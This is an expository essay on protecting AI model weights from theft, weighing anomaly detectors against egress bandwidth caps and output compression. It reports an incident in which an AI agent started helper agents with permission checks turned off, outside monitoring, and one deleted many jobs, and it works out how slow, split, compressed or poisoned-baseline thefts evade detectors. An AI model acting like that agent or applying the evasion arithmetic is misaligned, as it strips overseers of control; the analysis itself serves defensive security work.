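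Stealing a large model requires a wider channel. In *Analysis of high volumes of network traffic for Advanced Persistent Threat detection*, Marchetti, Pierazzi and colleagues (2016) examined all the traffic leaving a network of about 10,000 machines over five months. For each machine and day, they recorded the megabytes uploaded, the number of connections and the number of outside addresses. Their software scored how far the machine was from the average, how much it had changed from its previous two weeks, and how unusual that combination of changes was. The software does not read the contents of the traffic, so it works on encrypted traffic.

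The second of these scores does the most to raise the ranking of machines that usually upload little. In one test, a machine that usually uploaded 6.4 megabytes a day sent 9,004. Its change relative to its history was (9,004 − 6.4) ÷ 6.4, or about 1,406. The same extra 9 gigabytes from a machine that usually sends 10 gigabytes would be a change of only 0.9. The first machine came second in that day's ranking, ahead of one that had uploaded 46 gigabytes. In a ranking by bytes alone, it would have come seventh.

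Marchetti and colleagues repeated such tests on 140 days with uploads of different sizes. The table gives the median position of the machine that sent the stolen data, first in the learned ranking and then in the ranking by bytes. Position 1 is the most suspicious of the 10,000 machines.

| Machine's usual uploads | 50 MB stolen | 1 GB stolen | 5 GB stolen | 10 GB stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (1st percentile) | 42.5 / 353 | 3 / 34.5 | 1 / 10 | 1 / 5 |
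| Typical (median) | 117.5 / 323 | 9.5 / 34 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 5 |
| High (95th percentile) | 225 / 129.5 | 31 / 33 | 10.5 / 9.5 | 5 / 5 |

The learned ranking is far better than counting bytes for small thefts from quiet machines. For machines that upload a lot, it is no better, and for the smallest thefts it is worse. The 5-gigabyte column corresponds to stealing a terabyte over 200 days. A thief sending that much each day from a typical office machine would rank near the top of the list, but from a busy server would rank around tenth under either method.

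Two features of the test make the result look better than it is. Each upload lasted one day, so the machine's two-week history contained no earlier theft. In a theft lasting weeks, the stolen gigabytes would enter that history, and after about a week the median would rise to match. The machine would still stand out from its neighbours, but not from its own past. The system also ranks machines instead of raising alarms, so it has no false-alarm rate to compare with the others. An analyst who checks the top five machines every day makes 1,825 checks a year even if there is no theft.

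All these results are several years old, and Hopper's newest data dates from early 2020. The researchers also tested their own systems, almost entirely on attacks they had injected themselves. A review of a decade of later work, introduced by a commentary in Communications of the ACM, found major pitfalls in how researchers design and test learned security systems.

### One hundred boundaries

Monitoring weight storage could be a narrower task than any of these. A developer might keep its models in a store with 100 boundaries, which are points where data can leave, such as the gateway to a group of inference servers. Few machines would connect to the store, and each gateway would have a handful of permitted destinations. The jobs would also be predictable, because training runs save a checkpoint every few hours and an inference server loads the model when it starts. Once an hour, a detector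 would compare the traffic at each boundary with that boundary's baseline.

At 100 checks an hour, the detector makes 100 × 24 × 365 = 876,000 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about 9 false alarms a year. If there is one theft a year and the detector catches it, about one alarm in ten is real. The previous section's detector, which ran on all traffic, raised about 365 false alarms a year, even though its false-alarm rate was ten times lower.

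The result depends heavily on the two assumed rates, as the base-rate formula implies:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Precision with one theft a year | Precision with one theft in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 88 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 876 | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for such a store, so it is unclear which row applies. Hopper's rate was 0.12% of the logins it examined, which is slightly worse than the bottom row and would mean about three false alarms a day. Nadler and colleagues set their threshold at 2 in 100,000, close to the top row, but they were classifying internet domains, most of which look nothing like a channel for stolen data.

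The developer could at least test whether its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000. By the calculation in the previous section, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 harmless checks without an alarm. At 2,400 checks a day, that takes 125 days, whereas confirming the rate needed on all traffic would have taken years.

A device whose alarms are false nine times in ten would still fail Axelsson's test of what people will trust. But with nine false alarms a year instead of a thousand a day, the security team can spend two days on each one, call the engineer who ran the job, and treat the investigation as practice for a real theft.

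### Who keeps the environment regular

Nine false alarms a year across 100 boundaries is one per boundary every eleven years. The detector can only achieve this if almost nothing new happens at any boundary, or if someone registers changes with it in advance. If each boundary gets one unannounced but harmless new job a month, and each job raises one alarm, the detector produces 1,200 false alarms a year. A software update that changes the traffic at every boundary could raise 100 alarms in an hour, more than nine a year would add up to in a decade.

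Dropbox's staff helped keep its network regular. The company limited employees' access to what they needed for their work. Its security team reviewed the list of automated connections, approved the service accounts (accounts that belong to programs), and supplied a list of gateways. Hopper did worse where the network did not match the lists. Administrators at one remote office set up new laptops in a way that Hopper's filters did not recognise, which caused about 920 false alarms, a quarter of the total. Wrong records of what a machine was or who owned it caused half of the 18 missed attacks.

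Ho and colleagues say that at organisations where many users have broad privileges, better control of permissions would probably do more good than any detection.

This kind of order is hard to impose on a research lab, where researchers copy checkpoints to try out ideas and abandon jobs halfway. To keep the store predictable, a security team has to be able to refuse a copy, or at least require someone to register it first, which delays the people whose work the company values most. The arrangement is more realistic for finished models that serve users, because engineers already plan and record those releases. For checkpoints in active research, the rate of 1 in 100,000 looks optimistic.

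The developer could keep finished models in a strict store with a low alarm threshold and small experimental models in a looser one. The most capable unfinished model also belongs in the strict store because thieves would want it most, even though researchers need to examine it and will find the extra paperwork most frustrating for this model.

### When a simple rule does as well

Regular traffic keeps a learned detector's false alarms low, but it also makes rules easy to write. If a gateway has five permitted destinations, a list of the five catches a transfer to a sixth without any baseline. Storage machines that have no reason to look up outside domains can be blocked from doing so, which removes the need for a DNS detector there. The ranking by bytes did as well as the learned one for 10-gigabyte thefts from busy machines, and it is easy to explain to an analyst why a machine ranks high.

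Hopper provides the best evidence for learned detection. Its rule for certain credential switches caught 138 of the 147 attacks it applied to, and missed the other nine only because the records were wrong. The remaining 180 attacks left an ambiguous path, and anomaly scoring caught 171 of them, with fewer false alarms than the rule. Without the scoring, Hopper would have caught 42% of all the attacks instead of 94.5%.

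The scoring was necessary because the logs did not show who had made each login. Better authentication would remove some of that ambiguity. Dropbox had a few bastions, which are hardened gateways that require fresh proof of identity at every login. Hopper attributed a login from a bastion to the person named in the log. A developer that puts all access to its weights behind such gateways should have fewer ambiguous paths, and so less need for a learned detector.

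Machine learning may also help find good rules. The Stanford slides suggest using it to discover which features matter, then building an ordinary detector from them. For example, software trained on staged thefts might rely mostly on comparing how many copies of a model leave the store with how many inference servers have started. The developer could then make that comparison a rule, so that if 40 servers started and 41 copies left, someone would have to account for the extra copy.

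## The case for capping outbound bandwidth instead

Comparing copies with servers works only if someone knows how many copies there should be. An egress cap requires less knowledge because it limits the bytes that leave each day, regardless of who sends them or what they look like. Source code or a dissident's emails are small enough to fit under any limit that lets a business function, but a terabyte of weights may not be. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt hoped that a developer could set the limit low enough to stop an intruder in full control of the inference servers from getting the model out, while customers still received their answers.

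He estimated about a 25% chance that this would work cheaply and force a thief to defeat the building's physical security. He thought it about 60% likely that limiting and compressing uploads would be a useful line of defence even without such a guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and that no expert had reviewed the post.

### A meter, a budget and a limit

The developer first needs a metered boundary that all outgoing data must cross. This is fairly easy to set up for inference servers, which can sit on their own network with one or two exits, but much harder for a research cluster whose users connect to dozens of outside services. The cap does not cover data that leaves by an unmetered route, such as a drive carried out of the building or a copy made inside the cloud provider.

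The developer then sets a budget from what the business needs to send. Legitimate traffic is uneven, so the budget usually has two parts, a steady rate r and an allowance B for bursts. It works like a bucket that holds B gigabytes of credit and refills at r gigabytes a day. Every byte that leaves uses up credit, and when the bucket is empty, traffic has to wait. The most that can leave in t days is therefore

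maximum outflow = B + r × t

If a rate limit allows 1 terabyte (TB) a day plus a burst of 100 gigabytes, nobody can send more than 1.1 TB in a day, however they spread it out.

When outbound traffic reaches the limit, the system can raise an alarm or block further traffic. Only blocking guarantees that traffic stays within the limit, but it delays customers' answers if the developer has set the limit too low. A developer can also do both, with an alarm at 80% of the limit and a block at 100%.

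Anyone who takes over the right administrator's account can raise a bandwidth limit set in software, whether on a firewall or in the cloud provider's network. A slow cable can also impose the limit physically. A 100-megabit link carries at most about 1.08 TB a day, even if an intruder behind it changes every setting on every server. A 100-gigabit data-centre link can move that much in under 90 seconds.

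Greenblatt sketched a strong version of the hardware approach. The data centre would have a single entrance for cables, power and people, and guards would search staff on their way out. Splitters on the outgoing fibre would feed several independent meters, some of them made by an unusual manufacturing process in case ordinary chips contain a backdoor. The meters would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read. He also worried that data could leak through signals a byte counter misses, such as the timing of messages. He thought a developer could keep that leak negligible, but perhaps only if the intruder doesn't control the computers that operate the cable.

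The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a physical cap on outbound bandwidth from any enclave holding weights, so that a theft fails even if nobody detects it. Under the standard, each organisation should set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The cap is meant only for models much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. Organisations whose models don't meet this condition need a different control.

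### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. These included more than 100 security controls, most of which followed established practice at other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic singled out its "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as more specific to weights. They restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where the weights are kept.

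Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives several reasons for the company's limits on outbound bandwidth. Model weights are large, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. Unusual bandwidth use can also reveal a theft, and the system can then block the suspicious traffic. To set up the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which it says helped its detection and response in general. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside, and saw the limits as a step in that direction.

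The second of these reasons shows that Anthropic combined a cap with a volumetric detector, since blocking traffic because it looks unusual requires some idea of what is usual. Anthropic also acknowledged that the limit was not yet sufficient. It expected to reach, "over time", rates low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out before detection, but did not give the current rate in its announcement. It listed reducing the exceptions to its security controls and the ways around them as remaining work, without saying whether any of these concerned bandwidth.

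ASL-3 covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process weights, and state programmes that attack widely without singling out Anthropic. It leaves out state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to those systems or can request it. Anthropic said it left out the state programmes and the ten groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do.

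These exclusions apply to the whole security programme. A cap should in principle slow a foreign intelligence service as much as a criminal, but the intelligence service is more likely to find an unmetered route out of the network or gain access to the account that sets the limit.

The controls were still in place in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" more time-consuming and detectable, a weaker claim than prevention. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, again lists egress limits among ten main controls, alongside centralised monitoring with anomaly detection. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limit is among them. The blogger also reports Anthropic's view that no frontier developer, itself included,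 can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new attack methods.

Anthropic has since moved further towards isolation. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19, it had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity its staff would lose under extreme security, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put little of this effort into comparable physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old targets, shows that in February it also considered building behavioural models that would flag anomalous activity and adapt as its workflows changed. It chose the isolated environment and a method of verifying model outputs instead. That was a choice among experimental projects, and Anthropic still plans to use monitoring. By January 2027 it wants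 central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders.

### Dividing the file by the rate

The least time a theft can take is the size of the file divided by the capacity that the thief can use. That capacity includes the gap between the cap and normal traffic, plus any normal traffic the thief manages to displace. If W is the size of the weights, C the daily cap, L the legitimate daily traffic and f the share of it that the thief displaces, then

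days = W ÷ (C − L + f × L)

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB, its legitimate output is 1 TB a day, and outbound traffic is capped at 1.2 TB a day to leave room for busy days. A thief who leaves the customers' traffic alone can send 0.2 TB a day and needs five days to steal the weights. A thief who displaces a tenth of that traffic can send 0.3 TB a day and needs a little over three days, and one who takes over the whole link needs 20 hours.

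*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest case, in which the cap equals legitimate output and a thief takes all of the bandwidth. With a 1 TB model and 1 TB of output a day, the theft takes about one day. A reader objected that someone at OpenAI would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. That is a fair point, so one day is a worst case. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity and perhaps a small part of the bandwidth that legitimate output needs.

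The traffic estimate contains an arithmetic error. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day. The post assumes two bytes per token, counts half the tokens as output, and multiplies by four to get from OpenRouter's traffic to OpenAI's. But a trillion tokens at two bytes each make 2 TB, and the post gives 500 GB. Correcting this step raises the estimate to 4 TB a day, at which rate a 1 TB model could leave in six hours.

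Another reader used Google's published token counts to estimate that each data centre outputs 1 to 10 TB per day, for models of 1 to 10 TB. In the worst case, an attacker using all of that output could steal the weights in between 2.4 hours and ten days.

The developer also needs to cap the combined traffic from all its sites. Suppose ten data centres each hold a full copy of the model and may each send 1 TB a day. A thief who has broken into all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time it would take from one site, without exceeding any site's limit.

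Greenblatt expected the ratio of output to model size to be fairly favorable to the defender. He reasoned that a developer whose best model produced vastly more tokens than it had seen in training would do better to spend more on training. A common rule of thumb for training uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model's lifetime output should stay within a few orders of magnitude of its size. The later estimates are consistent with this, since 1 TB a day for a year is 365 times the size of a 1 TB model. But they rule out a lifetime cap smaller than the model, which was the most attractive possibility. Greenblatt also warned that the argument fails for cheaper, weaker models, which developers design to answer enormous numbers of requests.

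Caps give small files even less protection. Many organisations fine-tune a public model by training a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) and keeping it private. Under a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, an attacker can copy out a 100-megabyte adapter in 2.4 hours.

### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

The cap has to allow for everything a developer needs to send, but the developer can reduce that amount. Prompts are inbound, so they don't count toward the cap, and Greenblatt expected them to make up most of the tokens that a model processes. When a model drafts several answers and picks the best, only that one needs to be sent, and the model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay inside. Researchers who use the model heavily can work on machines in the same building, under a separate limit.

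Compressing the answers reduces outbound traffic the most. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that a language model assigned to it. A token with a probability of 90% takes about 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. The developer puts a copy of a weaker model, whose theft would not matter much, on each side of the boundary. The strong model writes an answer inside, the inner copy of the weak model compresses it, and the outer copy restores it exactly before it goes to the customer.

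Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much such methods compress data. The table applies their compression ratios to 1 TB of daily output and a 1 TB model, with a daily cap equal to the size of the compressed output.

| How answers cross the boundary | Compressed size ÷ original size | Cap per day | Days to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 1 TB | 1 |
| Compressed with a general 7-billion-parameter model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 |
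| Compressed with versions of that model tuned by topic | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 |
| Rewritten as briefly as possible, then compressed | 0.03 | 30 GB | 33 |
| Yes-or-no replies to a weaker model's questions | 0.004 | 4 GB | 250 |

The second and third rows show lossless compression of real chatbot conversations. The last two rows come from mathematics and coding problems, which may compress better than ordinary conversation, and their methods change the text that the customer receives. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues give a more cautious figure for the rewriting method than the one in the table, 20 days.

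The method in the last row is far from practical use. A small model attempts the problem, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revises it. Only the ten answers have to be sent out, at one bit each. Of the problems that the small model got wrong and the strong model could solve, this fixed between 23% and 72% on easier tests and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Customers would not accept a service that silently fails that often, so the 250-day figure describes what a reliable version might achieve.

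Greenblatt had thought lossless compression by a factor of 100 was plausible, though he called himself "radically uncertain". The measured factor on conversations is about 11. Sending answers to customers a few words at a time also limits the savings, because each packet needs addressing information. In his example, a message carries ten tokens for each of 128 customers and compresses to just over 100 bits, but the addressing information on an ordinary internet packet takes at least 320 bits. He assumed the developer would write its own network protocol to avoid this overhead.

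The thief can also compress the weights. Brown and Mazeika, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, report shrinking them by a factor of up to 16, which would cut the 11 days in the table to about 17 hours.

Even so, compression is the best argument for caps as a long-term strategy, because each improvement in compression slows every thief who uses the metered route. A theft that takes 11 days gives the security team time to notice and respond, and by the end of one that takes 250 days, the stolen model may be out of date.

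### Where a cap does better than a detector, and where it does worse

Caps also raise false alarms when legitimate traffic reaches the limit. Suppose this traffic follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 TB a day and a standard deviation of 0.1 TB.

| Cap per day | Harmless days that reach the cap | Days to send 1 TB in the spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 TB | 8 a year | 5 |
| 1.3 TB | 1 in 2 years | 3.3 |
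| 1.4 TB | 1 in about 87 years | 2.5 |

Real traffic is less predictable, and a popular new product could push it past any of these caps in an afternoon. A learned detector has no equivalent of the last column. A developer that raises its cap can calculate how much faster a theft becomes, but one that raises a detector's threshold has to guess how many more thefts it will miss, because it has only staged thefts to test on. Low alarm precision also does less damage with a cap that blocks traffic, because the cap limits the theft even if analysts have learned to ignore the alarm.

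A false block does more harm than a false alarm from a detector, though, because customers stop getting answers. The people who run the service will therefore press for a cap well above normal traffic, and a thief can use the difference. If the cap is 3 TB a day and normal traffic is 1 TB, the thief can send out 2 TB a day, enough to take 1 TB of weights in 12 hours.

A bandwidth cap is simpler to tune than an anomaly detector. It needs no training or baseline period, so an intruder who is already inside cannot skew the baseline to make theft look normal. But the cap has to rise with legitimate traffic. If traffic doubles and the model stays the same size, the cap has to double too, which halves the time a theft takes. Output was growing fast enough in 2025 for this to matter within months.

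A cap is stricter on employees than a contextual detector is. A researcher who opens checkpoints every day looks normal to the detector, but the cap limits how much they can send out regardless of their permissions. The cap's weakness is that some employees will need exceptions, for example to send a large dataset to a partner, and a thief could bribe or impersonate whoever can approve those exceptions. Anthropic already requires a written justification and a second person's approval for access to weights, and the access is time-limited. A developer could apply the same requirements to raising the cap.

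A learned detector handles large legitimate transfers much better than a bandwidth cap does. Copying a 1 TB model to a second data centre would use up a day's budget, while a detector can learn that such copies happen every Tuesday. A developer with a cap needs a separate route for these transfers. Greenblatt suggested training in one data centre and then physically carrying the weights to another, since they are valuable but take up almost no space. That works for a finished model that moves once every few months, but not for one still training at several sites. Caps, like learned detection, therefore fit inference servers best and active research worst.

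Caps are strongest against new methods of attack because they depend only on the number of bytes sent. For the same reason, they also apply to weights disguised as something harmless. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* named simplicity as the core advantage. People can make stronger arguments about the security of a small system on a simple processor than about that of a modern computer. A cap fails if data can leave by a route the designers forgot. It also doesn't stop an intruder who leaves the weights in place and uses stolen access to run the model unsupervised, which Greenblatt considered less bad than losing the weights but still a huge problem.

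An attacker who controls the monitoring can defeat a learned detector by altering the logs it reads or switching it off. A bandwidth cap enforced by software on the same servers is just as vulnerable. A slow cable, or a meter that the servers cannot access, keeps working even if the attacker controls everything behind it.

Monitoring can also fail without an attacker. The rud.is summary of Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helper agents with permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the helpers. The company found out because one of the helpers deleted a large number of jobs. No weights were involved, but the case shows that a detector needs complete records. A bandwidth cap at the network boundary would have applied to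 those agents even though they were unmonitored.

### A small budget for whatever looks odd

A cap helps a detector mainly by giving it more time. Suppose a detector has a 20% chance of catching the transfer on any given day. If the theft takes one day, the thief has an 80% chance of escaping detection. If the cap stretches the theft to 11 days, and each day's chance is independent, that falls to about 9%. The real gain is smaller because the chances are not fully independent, as with the daily pieces in Axelsson's unit-of-analysis problem. A cap also makes an impatient thief more likely to use all the bandwidth allowed, and even a crude volumetric detector should notice a link that is suddenly full day and night.

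A detector can make a cap much tighter. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, suggested sorting outgoing answers with the kind of filter described in the first section, which flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Ordinary text would pass, and flagged text would share a small daily budget. At 100 megabytes a day, sending out a 2 TB model as flagged text would take 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

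At about 2 kilobytes per answer, 1 TB of outbound traffic a day is 500 million answers. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of them would send analysts 5 million false alarms daily, which makes it useless as an alarm. The same filter can instead route flagged answers through a restricted channel, where the false positives would take up 10 gigabytes a day. If the developer caps the channel at exactly that much, every customer still gets an answer, and a 1 TB model would need at least 100 days to leave through it. The base-rate problem hardly matters, because nobody has to investigate the flagged answers one by one.

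The filter restricts only data that looks unusual. A thief who can disguise stolen weights as ordinary answers can still send them out within the main bandwidth limit, so Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model actually generated each answer.

A contextual detector can also help protect the cap itself. Changes to the limit, new exceptions and new network routes around the meter should be rare. If there are 20 a month, a security team can review every one, and any learned scoring is needed only to rank them for review. This is a much smaller job than judging the traffic. A software cap cannot stop an intruder who has the authority to raise it, but reviewing these changes can catch the intrusion.

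## The case that slow theft escapes volume-based detection

An egress cap limits how fast weights can leave, but on this view a thief can evade a volumetric detector by taking them slowly enough, even when the file is a terabyte. A detector that holds each machine to its own threshold is the easiest to evade. Cisco's *Data Hoarding Alarm Category* describes an alarm that goes off when one machine downloads more from internal servers than a threshold the software calculates from a baseline, so a thief who stays under that threshold never sets it off.

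The detector in the first section had the same weakness. It monitored a research machine whose daily traffic had a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes, so an extra 5 gigabytes a day barely changed the score. But an excess that lasts 200 days is much less likely to be chance than an excess on one day. If the detector adds up the daily excesses, the thief has to go even slower to avoid detection.

### Adding up the days

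The calculation below is a simple model for illustration, not a published result. Suppose that a server's outbound traffic varies independently from day to day, in a bell curve around a known average, with a standard deviation of σ gigabytes. A thief sends S gigabytes in equal parts over T days, which raises the daily average by S ÷ T. Each day, the detector calculates how much more probable that day's traffic would be with the theft under way than without it, and takes the natural logarithm of this ratio as the day's evidence. If the traffic is x gigabytes above average, then

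evidence from one day = (S/T) × x ÷ σ² − (S/T)² ÷ (2σ²)

On harmless days x averages zero, so the running total tends to fall. During a theft x averages S ÷ T, and each day adds (S/T)² ÷ (2σ²) on average. Over T days this comes to

accumulated evidence = S² ÷ (2σ²T)

A thief who takes twice as long to steal the weights sends half as much data each day. Each day then provides a quarter of the evidence, and there are twice as many days, so the total evidence halves.

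The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1/α), where α is the chance of a false alarm that the defender will tolerate. This threshold comes from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory which implies that, on harmless traffic, a running ratio of this kind has at most an α chance of ever reaching 1/α. With α at 1%, the ratio has to reach 100, so the total has to reach ln(100), or about 4.6. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) uses the same kind of threshold to test whether a server has tampered with a model's answers.

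On the research machine, stealing the 1,000-gigabyte file over 200 days would produce a total of 1,000² ÷ (2 × 10² × 200) = 25, more than five times the alarm threshold of 4.6. The total would reach that threshold after about 37 days, when less than a fifth of the file had been taken. Daily transfers of 5 gigabytes, which look harmless individually, are therefore fairly conspicuous when considered together.

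Setting the evidence equal to ln(1/α) gives the pace at which a theft begins to hide:

T = S² ÷ (2σ² × ln(1/α))

| Where the traffic leaves | Gigabytes sent | σ per day | A theft hides if it lasts longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A busy service | 1,000 | 100 | 11 days |
| One quiet server | 1,000 | 10 | 3 years |
| One quiet server, file shrunk 16 times | 62.5 | 10 | 4 days |
| 100 quiet servers, watched together | 1,000 | 100 in total | 11 days |
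| 100 quiet servers, file shrunk 16 times | 62.5 | 100 in total | Less than a day |

The detector's chance of raising an alarm rises gradually with the pace of the theft. At the pace in the last column, the chance is somewhat better than even. The detector would catch a theft at twice that pace about nine times in ten, and one at half that pace about one time in five.

The evidence grows with the square of the file size. Shrinking the file 16 times therefore cuts the evidence by a factor of 256, which is why the time falls from three years to four days. Weights are also easier to protect this way than most other secrets because they are larger. Sending a 1-gigabyte customer database from the quiet server in a single day produces evidence of 0.005, and no detector that only counts bytes could pick it out.

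Spreading the theft over 100 servers undoes much of this. Each server then sends 10 gigabytes, which is one standard deviation even if sent in a single day, so 100 detectors working separately would miss it. A detector that adds up the traffic from all the servers does better, but the independent variation of 100 servers adds up to ten times that of one, which returns the defender to the 11 days of the busy service.

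Traffic on real servers also rises and falls together, because customers send more requests on a Monday morning than on a Sunday night. If traffic on all 100 servers were perfectly correlated, its combined σ would be 1,000 gigabytes, and a thief could take a terabyte in a day, spread evenly among them, without standing out. But the correlation makes a thief who uses only a few servers easier to detect, because defenders can compare those servers with the others to see what is normal for a Monday.

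The tolerated false-alarm rate, α, matters much less than size or variation. Reducing α from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 doubles the evidence required for an alarm, so the thief can steal twice as fast without being detected.

### Reducing the variation

According to Rinberg and colleagues, the defender's two main advantages are that the weight file is large and that an inference server's behavior is largely predictable. The attacker's main advantage is that users expect to make an enormous number of requests every day. In the formula, the file's size makes S large, the server's predictability lowers σ, and the volume of requests raises σ.

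Here σ is the variation in traffic that the detector can't explain. A defender can't make the file much larger, but can reduce σ by explaining more of the traffic. Halving σ forces a thief to take four times as long to avoid detection.

A volume detector can miss more thefts if it ignores the time of day. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems, including nightly backups that ran at about 30 times the daytime level. A version of his volume detector that compared each amount with the same hour on earlier days found 29 of 39 staged bulk thefts, while a version that compared it with all hours of the day found 24. The difference was largest for sudden surges in copying between sites, where the hour-aware version found 7 of 14 and the other found 2, because the backups had made large swings look normal.

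Canale added these baselines after noticing that his recommended detector missed all 39 cases, so the test measures a fix for a known gap. The thefts were also spikes rather than slow leaks, but variation that can hide a spike hides a slow leak more easily.

On an inference server, requests predict outgoing traffic better than the time of day does. Nearly all the bytes the server sends should be answers to requests, so a detector can predict outgoing traffic from the number of requests and the length of the answers, then examine only the traffic that the prediction doesn't account for. The counting has to happen somewhere the intruder doesn't control. Brown and colleagues warn that these servers' resource use varies widely and that an attacker could hide in that variation.

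Channels that normally carry little traffic have little variation in which to hide a theft. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* reports that its detector can catch data smuggled through DNS lookups at rates as low as 0.7 bytes a second if the defender accepts a 1% false-alarm rate. The minimum detectable rate is higher if the limit on false alarms is stricter. As the earlier DNS example showed, a terabyte cannot leave at such rates in any useful time, so slow theft of weights can work only where legitimate traffic is already heavy.

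*Machine Learning for Detecting Data Exfiltration* (2020), a review of the field, gives a more practical reason that long-term theft escapes detection. It concludes that detectors based on network flows cannot catch it because the long time windows they would need take too much computation. That is a problem for a detector that compares months of detailed records. The test above needs only one running total per server, updated once a day, so running it on a few machines that hold weights takes very little computation.

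The test does favor the defender in other ways, because it assumes that the detector knows when the theft began, how much the thief takes each day and what the exact average would be without the theft.

### A baseline that moves

The last assumption matters most for slow theft. A detector has to estimate the average from past data, and an average taken over 30 days at the quiet server is typically off by 10 ÷ √30, or 1.8 gigabytes a day. A terabyte spread over three years adds only 0.9 gigabytes a day. No amount of waiting lets the detector separate that from the error in its own baseline. With a baseline of n days, the evidence becomes

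S² ÷ (2σ² × (T + T²/n))

For n = 30, the theft can escape detection if it lasts about five and a half months, instead of three years. With a full year of clean data, it must last about 16 months.

Legitimate traffic also changes. If the quiet server normally sends 40 gigabytes a day and its traffic grows by 1% a month, three months of growth add more than the whole theft. A detector with a fixed baseline would raise false alarms about this growth, so most defenders let the baseline follow recent traffic.

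By default, SolarWinds network-monitoring software calculates the baseline mean and standard deviation from the last seven days, so a theft at a steady rate soon becomes part of the baseline. Its excess over the baseline shrinks by a seventh of its original size each day and is gone after a week. The detector gets the equivalent of about three days of evidence, however long the theft continues. A thief can then take a terabyte from the quiet server undetected in about eight weeks instead of three years, even if the baseline has no other errors.

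An attacker can also train a detector by feeding it slightly unusual data until it accepts the traffic they plan to send later. Researchers call this poisoning, or a boiling-frog attack when it is done slowly. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested poisoning on traffic from Abilene, a research network with 12 main sites. The detector learned how traffic on the network's links normally rises and falls together, and flagged whatever did not fit. Trained on clean data, it missed 4% of staged denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

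When the attacker added an average of 10% to the traffic on the links involved over the previous week, the detector missed 24% of attacks. When the attacker instead increased the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, and the detector learned from each week in turn, it missed half. Simply making the model of normal traffic more detailed did not help.

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a follow-up paper, reports that the slow attacks need much less added traffic and take only moderately longer.

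These were floods on a backbone network, and nobody appears to have published the same experiment with stolen weights. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because the added traffic only prepares for a flood, while a thief can use it to carry out the weights. A service that sends 1 terabyte a day and grows by 5% a week sends just over a terabyte extra in the first two weeks.

An obvious precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), a study of detectors for industrial control systems, assumes the defender does this and explains why it isn't enough by itself. The precaution limits how far the attacker can push the detector at each step, but the attacker can take many steps, each building on the one before.

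The amount of past data the detector keeps makes a larger difference. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that flags anything more than a set distance from the average of past data. If the detector keeps all its data, each new point moves the average a little less than the one before, so the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with how far they want to move the average. If it keeps only a fixed amount of recent data, the number grows in proportion to the distance. Suppose the detector starts with 30 days of data, at one point a day, and the attacker supplies every new point. Under the paper's update rules, moving the average by five times the permitted distance takes about 12 years if the detector keeps all its data, and about 150 days if it keeps the equivalent of 30 days.

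A detector that remembers everything also adapts very slowly to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov show that a defender can instead put a strict limit on an attacker's gains, either by capping the share of the training data that any attacker can supply or by stepping in when false alarms pass a set rate. False alarms rise because dragging the average towards an attack moves it away from ordinary traffic, some of which then looks abnormal. The cap is hard to apply to a compromised inference server, since the intruder may control everything it sends. It makes more sense for a baseline that covers many servers, most of which the intruder has not reached.

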